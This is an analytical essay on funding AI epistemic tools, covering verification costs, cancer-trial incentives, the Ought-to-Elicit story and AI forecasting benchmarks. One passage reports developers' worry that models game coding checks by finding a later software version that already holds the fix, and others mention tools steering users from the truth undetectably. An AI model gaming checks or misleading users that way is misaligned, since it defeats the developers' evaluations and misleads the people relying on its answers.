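In April 2026 Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt returned to the subject for Forethought, asking what happens when AI does most of the research and programming. They write that two years earlier, the main obstacle to better epistemic tools was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026, the obstacle was more often that nobody had made the effort to build the tools. As AI takes over that work, they expect progress to be limited mainly by computing power, trust and ground truth.

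The number of engineers or start-ups in a field is a poor guide to how neglected it is if anyone with enough computing power can have the software written in a week. It makes more sense for a funder to ask how much money and attention goes to whatever is still scarce.

Computing power is scarce, but companies already spend so much on it that another million dollars would add almost nothing. The share that goes to epistemic tools is neglected. Forethought therefore suggests persuading AI companies, governments and large philanthropists to set aside computing power for these tools, and helping them learn which ones are worth building. A small funder could pay for that persuasion, though it would be hard to tell afterwards whether it had changed a company's plans.

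However fast AI improves, people have to use a tool for some time before they trust it, so an early lead could last. This could be harmful, since a mediocre tool that becomes popular first may keep its users after better ones appear. Forethought doubts that building tools earlier makes this more likely, because some tool will come first anyway. It favours methods that let outsiders inspect how a tool works and measure what it does. Organisations that can't afford to compete on computing power could publish such evaluations, which might cost less than building a rival tool.

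Computing power cannot supply a missing ground truth. Developers can ask human experts to judge the answers instead, but the experts take up a growing share of the budget as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose a tool needs $900,000 of engineering and $100,000 of expert judgement. If automation cuts the engineering to $50,000, the experts' share rises from a tenth of the cost to two-thirds. Forethought fears that a lack of good judgements could lead to epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool steers people away from the truth and nobody can detect it. The extra benefit per month of speed-up would then be negative.

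One reader who commented on Forethought's essay was more optimistic about the market, arguing that as more businesses adopt AI, they will have a stronger incentive to demand systems that are correct rather than pleasant. But this pressure would do little about the subtle errors that customers never notice, and those errors matter most for epistemic misalignment.

Some work on ground truth is worth starting before automation arrives. For example, a funder could pay researchers to develop a training method in which a system improves by setting itself problems, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did by playing against itself. For epistemic tools, the hard part is finding a version that rewards true answers over persuasive ones. Forethought thinks models may be able to learn from such a method before they can invent it, so a person who invented it first could bring the benefits forward.

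Collecting human data is a less speculative choice. Forethought suggests gathering people's judgements about what wise decisions look like, or recording researchers' internal discussions so that later systems can learn from them. The team building the evidence-weighing tool could ask health officials in 2027 to record what they believe at each stage of a decision and why. An AI system in 2029 may be able to analyse those records for almost nothing, but if nobody keeps them in 2027, it will have only the officials' memories to work from.

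## Why verifiable projects tend to be less neglected

Paying to record how health officials weigh evidence makes sense only if nobody else is likely to do it. A general argument suggests that companies will leave such work alone and concentrate on tasks that are easier to check:

1. Developers can train AI more easily on tasks with good checks.
2. Buyers pay more readily for results they can check.
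3. Companies therefore build tools for these tasks first.
4. A grant for such a tool therefore changes little.
5. Funders should therefore lean towards targets that are hard to verify.

*Our Mission*, by the nonprofit research lab Ought, contains an early version of this worry. Ought predicted that machine learning would transform every area with plenty of data and easily measurable goals, such as trading, translation and driving. It feared that thinking would fall behind, because most thinking happens unrecorded in people's heads and the benefits of a good plan take a long time to appear.

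The evidence that good checks make training easier is strong. The evidence that companies avoid tasks without them is much weaker.

### What developers trained on first

Wei's five properties explain why a good check helps, and the order in which companies chose training tasks fits his account. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for an Epoch AI newsletter. They report that developers began with mathematics and coding, where answers were verifiable, and only later moved to office work.

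Even in coding, building a reliable check takes a lot of work. The interviewees worried most that a model would find a way to score well without doing the task. For example, it might look up a later version of the software that already contains the fix. One supplier said preventing this takes many rounds of revision.

### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a model of what happens when companies try to sell the results. Every task in it has two costs. The cost to automate is what it takes for an AI system to do the task, and the cost to verify is what it takes for a person to find out whether the system did it properly. In words, their formulas are

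cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth is known ÷ expert's experience

A task's complexity is roughly how much someone would have to measure to do it. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating the task but doesn't directly change the cost of verifying it.

The cost of a check includes the whole wait for mistakes to show up, even if the expert spends only an hour on it, because someone remains responsible for any mistake not yet found. If a programming error shows up in a day but a bad business strategy takes two years to fail, checking the strategy costs 730 times as much with the same expert. Hiring a better expert may not lower the cost. One with twice the experience who charges three times as much makes the check 50 per cent more expensive.

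Firms in the model automate a task when that costs less than paying a person. They can afford to verify it when the check costs less than they are willing to spend on checking. Combining these two conditions gives four kinds of work:

- **Safe Industrial Zone:** cheap to automate and affordable to verify, such as a program that sorts invoices.
- **Runaway Risk Zone:** cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, such as a strategy memo that an AI system writes for a few cents.
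- **Human Artisan Zone:** hard to automate but affordable to verify, such as repairing an old boiler, since anyone can feel whether the radiators are warm.
- **Pure Tacit Zone:** hard to automate and too expensive to verify, such as winning the trust of a rival ministry.

Catalini and colleagues also define a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. They expect it to widen because computing power keeps growing and human time does not. The gap can understate the problem, since the two shares may cover different tasks. If the shares were 60 per cent and 40 per cent, the gap would be 20 percentage points even if people could not afford to verify any of the tasks that AI does cheaply.

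All of this comes from a model. Catalini and colleagues did not measure either cost for a real task, and the data they cite come from other people's studies. Their main evidence about buyers is that AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. But generative AI also did these things well early on, so they might have sold first anyway. Buyers may also simply like answers that feel easy to check, whether or not they are. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain can read the answer in seconds without being able to tell whether it is right.

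People also pay human experts for advice they can't check, as when clients rely heavily on the reputation of lawyers and management consultants. The model can partly account for this, because buyers with more at stake will spend more on checking. A drug company deciding whether to begin a $100 million trial might pay $200,000 for experts to examine an AI system's advice. A local health department with an equally hard question might have $2,000 to spend on this. The same tool could then be easy to sell to the company but almost impossible to sell to the department.

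Catalini and colleagues also give a reason to expect companies to enter areas that are hard to verify. They argue that competition pushes firms to deploy unchecked AI, because the firm keeps the profit while others bear much of the risk. If so, the market will supply plenty of tools for weighing evidence but will neglect checking whether they work.

### Evidence from cancer trials

The claim that companies prefer quick results has better support outside AI. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studied cancer treatments. To sell a cancer drug in the United States, a company usually has to show that the drug helps patients live longer, which takes a long time if most of them would survive for years anyway. A private company funded a 3-year trial for prostate cancer that had spread, while the government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year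 trial for prostate cancer that had not spread.

The economists matched clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for 201 groups of patients, most of them defined by a type of cancer and how far it had spread. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 per cent fewer trials on average. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, with a survival rate of about 10 per cent, had nearly 12,000 trials, while cancers that had not spread, with a survival rate of about 70 per cent, had just over 6,000. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

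Blood cancers offer a way to test whether researchers just had fewer good ideas for treating early cancers, because regulators accept surrogate endpoints for blood cancers. These are early signs, such as blood cell counts, that stand in for survival. Blood cancers had 112 per cent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. After adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost, the difference was 59 to 78 per cent. Among blood cancers, the number of trials did not fall as survival rose.

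The difference in the number of trials between blood cancers and other cancers disappeared for cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials among these fast-killing cancers too. Budish and colleagues roughly estimate that shortening the wait for results by one year raises research investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

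Long waits also deterred public funders, but less than they deterred companies. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known funder. The funder was unknown for about half of all trials, so the overall split between public and private money is uncertain. All six preventive treatments that regulators had approved depended on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. By the study's rough estimate, Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits.

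The analogy with AI fails in several ways. A company can't sell a cancer drug without evidence that it works, but it can sell a tool for weighing evidence without any. Some of the effect may also come from patents. They last a fixed time, usually from the date of invention, so a long trial uses up years in which the company could have sold the drug without competition. Budish and colleagues could not separate this from corporate impatience. Patent length hardly matters for software that may be obsolete within two years, long before a 20-year patent would expire.

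Survival takes a long time to measure, but the result is unambiguous. The study is therefore good evidence about tasks whose results arrive late, such as a forecast for 2040, but weak evidence about tasks that have no agreed test, such as defining manipulation by chatbots.

The results for blood cancers suggest that a trusted early sign of success can draw companies into work they had avoided. But the sign has to be valid. PSA, a protein in the blood, tends to rise as prostate cancer progresses, yet a drug that lowers PSA may not help patients live longer. User satisfaction could mislead the developers of an advice tool in the same way.

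### Companies also pay for judgment

Much of the world's best-paid work is hard to verify. Law firms, consultancies and managers sell judgment, and AI companies would like to sell it too. If AI companies are willing to pay for ways to train models in judgment, a skill can be hard to verify without being neglected.

AI companies already spend a lot on training environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. The grader may be a program or another model that follows criteria written by an expert. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

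Actual spending seems to have started much lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending on environments for coding and computer use at tens of millions of dollars a year and forecasts that it will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Companies that supply human-made training data have taken in more. According to *Feeding the machine*, an article about that industry, Surge reportedly earned more than $1 billion in a year and Scale $870 million.

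These sums cover everything from bug fixes to ratings of chatbot answers, so they don't show how much money goes to tasks that require judgment. Barber and Denain's interviews suggest that companies still prefer tasks whose results can be checked. One major area of growth was office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said AI companies focus on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office work is both. But the examples also included making slides from a short brief, where quality is partly a matter of taste.

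In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost to automate a task falls as a company collects knowledge that its rivals lack, including what experts know but have never written down. They note that measuring a complex task is expensive, and that often only the prospect of private profit justifies the expense. A bank may therefore pay experts to write down how they assess a loan, while nobody has a similar reason to pay philosophers to write down how they assess a definition.

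Elicit, which sells AI research tools, has gone beyond office work with BioDecisionBench, a test of advice on major decisions in drug development. It built the test because most existing ones covered narrow tasks or scored only the final answer. Elicit reports that its research agent raised 76.7 per cent of the key considerations, against 68.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5 Max, a general-purpose model. Elicit designed the test on which its own product scored higher, and raising a consideration is easier than giving it the right weight. Still, building the test suggests that Elicit expects some customers to pay for judgment.

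### Why some fields may still lag

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), takes some comfort from this commercial demand. Much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, is hard to evaluate, but so are business strategies, product designs and new approaches to curing cancer. Carlsmith therefore expects companies to work hard on better evaluation methods, which alignment researchers could then use.

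He also cautions that the methods may arrive too late, since companies may automate AI development long before they automate biology. The methods may also be good enough for business but not for safety. A company can try again if a training run fails because of a bad idea, but it may not get a second chance if it wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe. There may also be no second chance when a tool gives bad advice on a single irreversible decision, such as whether to release an AI system that can design viruses.

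Carlsmith thinks work is much harder to evaluate in some fields than in others. Parts of AI development have a single number to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Biology and physics usually have no such number, but experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes, and experts have often come to agree. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about the future, people can only think and argue. He defines it by how people can check the work, not by how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it does not count because physicists could test its predictions.

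Commercial demand will probably help most where experiments can correct the evaluators. A drug company that misjudges a research plan eventually sees the drug fail and can adjust how it judges the next plan, but philosophers get no such correction. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that developers can measure AI capabilities by revenue, whereas they can evaluate alignment only by human judgment, which may be faulty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that the result could be a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment, even if no AI system tried to sabotage it.

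Conceptual research may not lag as far behind as this suggests. In 2025, Carlsmith already considered leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, even though the field lacks agreed answers. He also points out that getting feedback on an argument does not require waiting for a physical experiment.

### What a grant would change

Heavy commercial spending makes it hard for a small grant to matter. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a training task usually costs $200 to $2,000. At the higher price, $1 million buys 500 tasks and $1 billion buys 500,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that using each task takes about $2,400 in computing power, or $1.2 million for 500 tasks. A funder that had spent its $1 million on tasks could not afford to train a model on them, and would have to persuade an AI company to use them.

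A grant for verifiable work can still achieve something that companies would not. Suppliers sell some tasks exclusively to one customer, who pays roughly four or five times the normal price to keep competitors from using them. A funder could instead publish its tasks so that small teams working on epistemic tools could use them. It could also fund a tool that officials need sooner than any company plans to release one. When other people are already working on a problem, a funder has reason to ask what specific gap a project would fill, and a good applicant should be able to name one.

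Even if a grant for verifiable work changed little, the same grant for hard-to-verify work might not change more. Suppose $1 million has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a forecasting tool forward by one month, an expected gain of 0.9 months. The same money spent on an evidence-weighing tool has a 5 per cent chance of bringing it forward by a year, an expected gain of 0.6 months. If a month of either tool is worth the same, the funder should choose forecasting. The evidence-weighing tool is the better choice only if its chance of success exceeds 7.5 per cent, and few funders could tell a 5 per cent chance from a 10 per cent chance.

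### Checkable work that nobody buys

The five-step argument treats work that is easy to check as work that people will pay for. A funder will make fewer mistakes by asking about the two separately:

| | Many paying customers | Few paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to verify** | Fixing bugs in business software | Forecasting cholera cases in districts that cannot afford to pay |
| **Hard to verify** | Advising a drug company on which treatment to test next | Clarifying what counts as manipulation by a chatbot |

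The cholera forecasts would suit a cautious funder, because local case counts would show within weeks how accurate they were, and no company has much reason to produce them soon. Checking whether government reports describe their sources correctly would also suit such a funder. A better general-purpose model might soon do either job at little cost. But it would still need local case counts to forecast cholera well, so collecting those may be the most lasting use of the money.

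Companies will probably build the drug adviser without help. A grant may be better spent on independent tests of such products than on another product, because sellers have little reason to publish their products' failures. Defining manipulation is the most neglected of the four examples, but it is also the one where a grant could most easily fail without anyone noticing.

The tool for health officials does not clearly belong in either column, because governments could afford it but might not trust it enough to buy it. A funder could check this fairly cheaply by asking several health ministries what evidence they would need.

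### From Ought to Elicit

Ought began with questions that had no obvious customer and whose answers were hard to verify. It wanted machine learning to help people to decide whether to have a medical procedure, or to work out the risks of deploying an AI system. Ought (2019) wrote that researchers knew how to train machine learning systems only when they had clear measures of success or could easily give feedback.

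Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, recommended grants to Ought of $525,000 in 2018, $1 million in 2019 and about $1.6 million in 2020. Its *Ought — General Support (2018)* describes the research as "both important and neglected". It says further funding would depend mainly on whether Ought's progress impressed Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers, and that other measures of success mattered less at that stage. Open Philanthropy had no score to use, so it relied on expert opinion. It made the grants because the research was relevant to AI alignment, and its case for them did not include a commercial product.

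Ought's early experiments tested whether people could answer hard questions by dividing them into smaller ones. When an experiment failed, the team often could not tell whether the method was bad or the task was unsuitable. In a public Q&A in August 2022, Ought gave this as one reason for building a product, since real users would help it choose which tasks to study. It also said that research and product development can conflict, because an impressive research result may be useless to customers, and researchers may learn nothing from building the most useful feature. One team member thought a for-profit company would find it harder to handle this conflict well.

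The product was Elicit, which began by helping researchers review scientific literature. Ought reported about 1,500 monthly users in April 2022 and hoped that Elicit would eventually help with any task involving evidence, plans or decisions. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and moved most of its staff there. The new company had raised $9 million, nearly three times Open Philanthropy's three grants combined. By then Elicit had more than 200,000 monthly users. Ought kept a stake in the company and expected to do very little itself for the next few years.

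Elicit's later choices partly fit the idea that companies prefer results they can check. Foresight Institute's *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, a profile of Elicit's chief executive, lists life sciences as the company's current focus, and Elicit has held more than 500 conversations with large drug companies and outside advisers. In May 2026, Elicit published accuracy figures based on 994 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough reviews of medical evidence. Its searches found 95 per cent of what they should have, and it scored 96 per cent on extracting data. Searching and extraction are among the easiest parts of an evidence synthesis to check. BioDecisionBench fits less well, because it shows a company investing in advice that is much harder to score.

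None of this shows how much sooner the tools arrived because of the grants. Philanthropy paid for several years of work before private investors put in their $9 million, but another company might have built something similar anyway. General-purpose models are also now a fairly close substitute, at least on Elicit's own test, where Claude Opus 5 Max raised more than two-thirds of the key considerations. Ought also said in its mission statement that it hoped AI would help people reflect on their personal goals and help societies resolve conflicts over values, but drug companies have little reason to pay for either.

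## Forecasting as a test of the argument

Forecasting is a better test of the five-step argument than Elicit's history, because forecasts were easy to score from the start and the field drew money from both philanthropists and investors. If the argument is right, companies would have made fast progress even without grants. Progress has been fast, and companies now make many of the best systems, but it is less clear whether the grants contributed much.

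### Parity on ForecastBench

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced an ongoing test that ranks AI systems against superforecasters on questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

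The institute's results don't establish that the best AI systems forecast as accurately as superforecasters. The top system came from a company called Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41 per cent chance of a gap at least as large as the one the institute found. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the chance would be 14 to 16 per cent. Luck could therefore explain any of these gaps, but with so few questions, the test could also have missed a real difference.

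Half the questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices. AI systems have an advantage on these because they can look up a lot of data quickly, and they matched superforecasters in May 2026. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often require judgment about one-off events. By July, Cassi's system had become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model read their reasoning and produce a final probability.

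The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems answered later questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for the difficulty of each set of questions. It warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, replied within days with *Not So Fast*, which objects that the institute compared improving machines with a one-time measurement of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also thinks many market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, are too easy to answer from records. Its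 clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data.

Good Judgment has money at stake, but these objections are reasonable. Its evidence that superforecasters are still ahead is weaker. It cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. It adds that before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were 100 per cent sure of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90. The superforecasters were right, but under the Brier score, a correct forecast of 100 per cent beats a market forecast of 92 per cent by only 0.0064 points. If there had been no cut, they would have done worse than the market by about 0.15 points, enough to cancel the gain from 24 correct calls.

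Another worry is that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question, and Good Judgment points out that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 423,396 forecasts to see how much they improved on the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After adjusting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

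The test is slightly harsh, since it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one forecasters saw. It also includes many older models. But even compared with the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying it. Dominus gives these scores for market questions on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
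| Anyone who always answers 50 per cent | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models had no access to news, so their score without the price is weak evidence of how a company's full system would do. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove that a model copied it, because a good forecaster will often agree with the market. Superforecasters used the price too, and one of them wrote that 36 per cent seemed about right. But officials can read a market price for free, so a forecasting tool is most useful to them on questions that have no market, which this part of ForecastBench doesn't test.

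### Metaculus's head-to-head tests

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a test that avoids most of these problems. It recruits ten professional forecasters to answer new questions each season and hides their forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus selected the ten best bots using only the other questions, so that a bot could not join the team through good luck on the questions used to compare the teams. It then combined each team's forecasts into a single forecast for each question.

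The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores for every season. The third column shows what each score would mean on a yes-or-no question where the Pros gave the correct answer a probability of 60 per cent.

| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability if the Pros said 60% | Clear win for the Pros? |
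|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% | No |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then nearly closed the gap before the next comparison. The spring result is compatible with anything from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one seen in summer about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

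Good Judgment's July statement that Metaculus's Pros had won every season "by a large margin" was based on results from 2024 and 2025. The newer results make near-parity between bots and human forecasters much more believable, because the human forecasts are fresh and the bots cannot copy them. But the newer results cover only questions that resolve within a few months.

The Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which humans and bots compete on about fifty questions, is less informative. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. On 20 August a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup, with four other bots in the top ten. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares these contests to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen and might be expected to emphasise the results. The rankings also favour entrants that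 answer many questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's research, reports that one simple bot placed 33rd among more than 1,100 entrants in the spring Cup, and also 33rd among the 54 that had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

Live contests are worth the effort because tests on past events have been unreliable. One paper reported that a model beat a human crowd on 177 questions that had already resolved. The model won only after its forecasts received a statistical correction that the crowd's did not, and the result did not replicate on another set of questions. The model may also have seen articles written after the events.

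### The companies that built the forecasters

Most leading systems come from small companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic, Preseen and Cassi. These companies usually start with a general model from a large AI company and add a scaffold, which is software that guides the model through research and forecasting. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7 per cent, with a list of 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent.

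These companies can also make money by betting on their own forecasts, which nobody can do with advice on conflicting evidence. Preseen's founder told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25 per cent. A company with a good forecasting system therefore does not have to persuade a buyer that its forecasts are accurate.

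The profits do not prove that these systems have better judgment than people because, as Alexander notes, an AI can search hundreds of small markets for mistakes that a person would not have time to find. Preseen's founder did not expect to make such profits again, because the AI had already exploited most of the easy opportunities and others were competing for the rest. De Neufville now thinks judgment matters less to forecasting accuracy than he once thought, because people often use it as a substitute for research they have no time to do. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

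The companies' lead over general models is short. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put it at about six months in November 2026. The Metaculus summary had estimated nine months, using rough arithmetic. In autumn 2025, the five best scaffolded bots beat the same kind of model without a scaffold by 5 to 11 points per question. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so they would need 6 to 12 months to catch up.

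Competing also takes little money. In a survey of bot makers, development time hardly correlated with scores, and some bots in the top ten took less than 40 hours to build. The top fifteen prizewinners spent about $1.40 per question to run their bots. A funder who spent $1 million on another general-purpose forecasting bot in 2026 would therefore gain a lead of a few months in a field where hobbyists do well.

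### What philanthropy paid for

Most of the traceable philanthropic money went to measuring AI forecasters. Open Philanthropy paid to maintain and update ForecastBench for three years. Its *Metaculus forecasting tournaments* records a recommended $532,400 for tournaments between language models and humans. Good Ventures' *FutureSearch* lists $606,600, awarded in March 2024, for a public test of how well models forecast geopolitical events. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute forecasting benchmark* describes a further $100,000 for a collaboration with a university laboratory.

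The last three grants came from a programme on the risks of advanced AI, which had asked for tests of AI agents on important real-world tasks. Open Philanthropy apparently wanted to find out what AI could do, and may not have been trying to speed up forecasting.

In May 2025 its forecasting programme recommended another $356,000 to FutureSearch for research on generating questions automatically, with the results free to the public, according to Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch*. The grant brought FutureSearch's total to nearly $1 million. Finnveden had recommended this kind of work a year earlier.

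Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund supported forecasting platforms, research on methods, tournaments, and projects to get important decision-makers to use forecasts. Coefficient Giving's staff also often predict the results of their grants and later check whether they were right.

In the fund's last call for proposals, which favoured forecasting over sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving said it was optimistic about AI forecasters because they would be cheap enough to use widely and were improving fast. It thought general models might match superforecasters before 2030 even if nobody adapted them for forecasting. This suggests that AI forecasting would succeed without grants, so it is a poor reason to fund it. The work that Coefficient Giving thought AI companies might neglect, such as removing subtle errors and flattery, mostly came under sound reasoning.

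The call partly allowed for this. Anyone proposing another test of accuracy had to show that it would improve on ForecastBench and Metaculus. Coefficient Giving also wanted forecasts to be relevant, meaning they could change what somebody does. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rose from 45 to 60 per cent, for example, most organisations might have no reason to do anything differently. Coefficient Giving also hoped to fund tools that explain forecasts or turn vague questions into ones that can be scored.

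Coefficient Giving announced the fund's closure on 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after the deadline for proposals. It gave no reason there or on the fund's page. At the time, Metaculus's latest comparison still had the Pros 20 points ahead, and the institute did not report likely parity until almost five months later, which suggests that the fund did not close because AI had made it unnecessary. Coefficient Giving's other funds still make some forecasting grants, so the closure is not good evidence that forecasting was no longer neglected.

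### Did the grants bring in the builders?

On one reading, philanthropists attracted private builders by creating a trusted measure. A new company can enter a public tournament and show investors how it ranked. xAI and Google DeepMind, which have little need for publicity, have also submitted systems to ForecastBench. Tournaments also help developers improve their systems. Metaculus runs a small contest every two weeks, and 54 per cent of the bot makers it surveyed found the contest useful for this purpose. These builders may have responded to a quick and credible score as drug companies did to early signs of success in blood cancer trials.

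On the other reading, the grants paid for something that was already coming. Prediction markets and stock markets score forecasts every day and pay the winners far more than Metaculus does. Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026) lists $175,000 a year in prizes for bot makers, less than a tenth of what Preseen said it made on Kalshi in seven months. The general models that the bots depend on were also improving for unrelated reasons. In Metaculus's first four tournaments, the choice of model mattered more than anything the bot maker added, and simple bots finished in the top five.

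The trend was also visible in advance. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended past progress in a straight line and predicted parity in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Parity was likely reached four months before the central date. The forecast's accuracy suggests that nothing unusual happened in the final year. But it can't show how progress would have gone without the benchmark, because the benchmark was already running when the institute made the forecast.

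The second reading seems more likely for the accuracy of the systems, since so much of it comes from general models. The grants also paid for a public comparison with humans, which the market might not have supplied. Preseen has good reason to talk about its winnings, but a start-up that lost money on Kalshi would want to keep quiet. Without ForecastBench and Metaculus, outsiders would have to rely on what companies chose to disclose and on tests using past events.

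Better evidence could help decide between the two readings. Interviews with founders and investors might show whether they committed money before or after the tournaments began, and whether a ranking ever led to an investment. Engineers at large AI companies could say whether they have chosen one version of a model over another because of its ForecastBench score. If they mostly use private tests or trading results, the public measures probably did little to speed up development.

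Researchers could also check whether forecasting improved faster relative to general ability after ForecastBench began in 2024 than before, as it should have if the grants mattered. A fair test would need questions whose answers none of the models had seen, and these are hard to find for the older period. It would be easier to plan the comparison before a new benchmark appears. For example, a funder could publish a benchmark for one neglected type of question, leave a similar type without one for a year, and then see whether companies' models had improved more on the first.

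The four grants with known amounts total about $1.6 million. They were worth the money if they brought accurate AI forecasting forward by one month and that month was worth at least $1.6 million to the public. The month's value depends on whether anyone uses the forecasts. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a successful forecaster, calls the field a solution in search of a problem and argues that funders should start with a problem and then see what would solve it.

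One early public use of AI forecasting is Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which publishes political forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch next to those of human experts, along with the systems' reasoning. Publishing the reasoning partly answers de Neufville's complaint that decision-makers seldom know what to do with a single probability. They also need to know what would make the event more or less likely.

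### What remains neglected within forecasting

Health officials considering whether to close schools during an outbreak mainly want to know how much closing them would change the chance that hospitals fill up. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens, comes closer to answering them than a forecast of whether hospitals will fill up. Prediction markets rarely offer such questions, partly because they must refund every bet if the condition does not come true.

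FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts, but good evidence of their quality is lacking. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told him in November 2026 that they expected gradual improvement, but that the systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better test, which will need many questions because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10 per cent chance, 1,000 questions will produce about 100 scores.

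Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead the officials. Suppose severe and mild outbreaks are equally common, and ministries close schools in 80 per cent of severe outbreaks and 20 per cent of mild ones. The table gives the chance that hospitals fill up.

| | Schools close | Schools stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Severe outbreak | 60% | 70% |
| Mild outbreak | 5% | 10% |
| All outbreaks | 49% | 22% |

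Closing schools helps in both kinds of outbreak. But a forecaster who knows only whether schools closed should say 49 per cent if they did and 22 per cent if they did not, because schools close mostly in severe outbreaks. An official who read the bottom row as cause and effect would keep schools open and make things worse.

A causal forecast removes this problem by comparing like with like, as the first two rows do. Alexander's sources suggest building one from many conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether the outbreak is severe, produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI system. The method still fails if it leaves out an important factor, and nobody can check the answer against what would have happened if the schools had stayed open.

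The Forecasting Research Institute's solution is to use *Freeciv*, a free version of *Civilization*, in which players build rival empires. Researchers can reload a saved game as often as they like. They might make two copies of a game that differ only in whether one player has discovered gunpowder, and ask an AI system for that player's chance of winning in each. Then they could play each copy to the end 1,000 times. If the player wins 420 games with gunpowder and 300 without it, gunpowder raises the player's chance of winning by about 12 percentage points, give or take 4. A system that predicted an increase of 10 points would have done well, unlike one that predicted 40.

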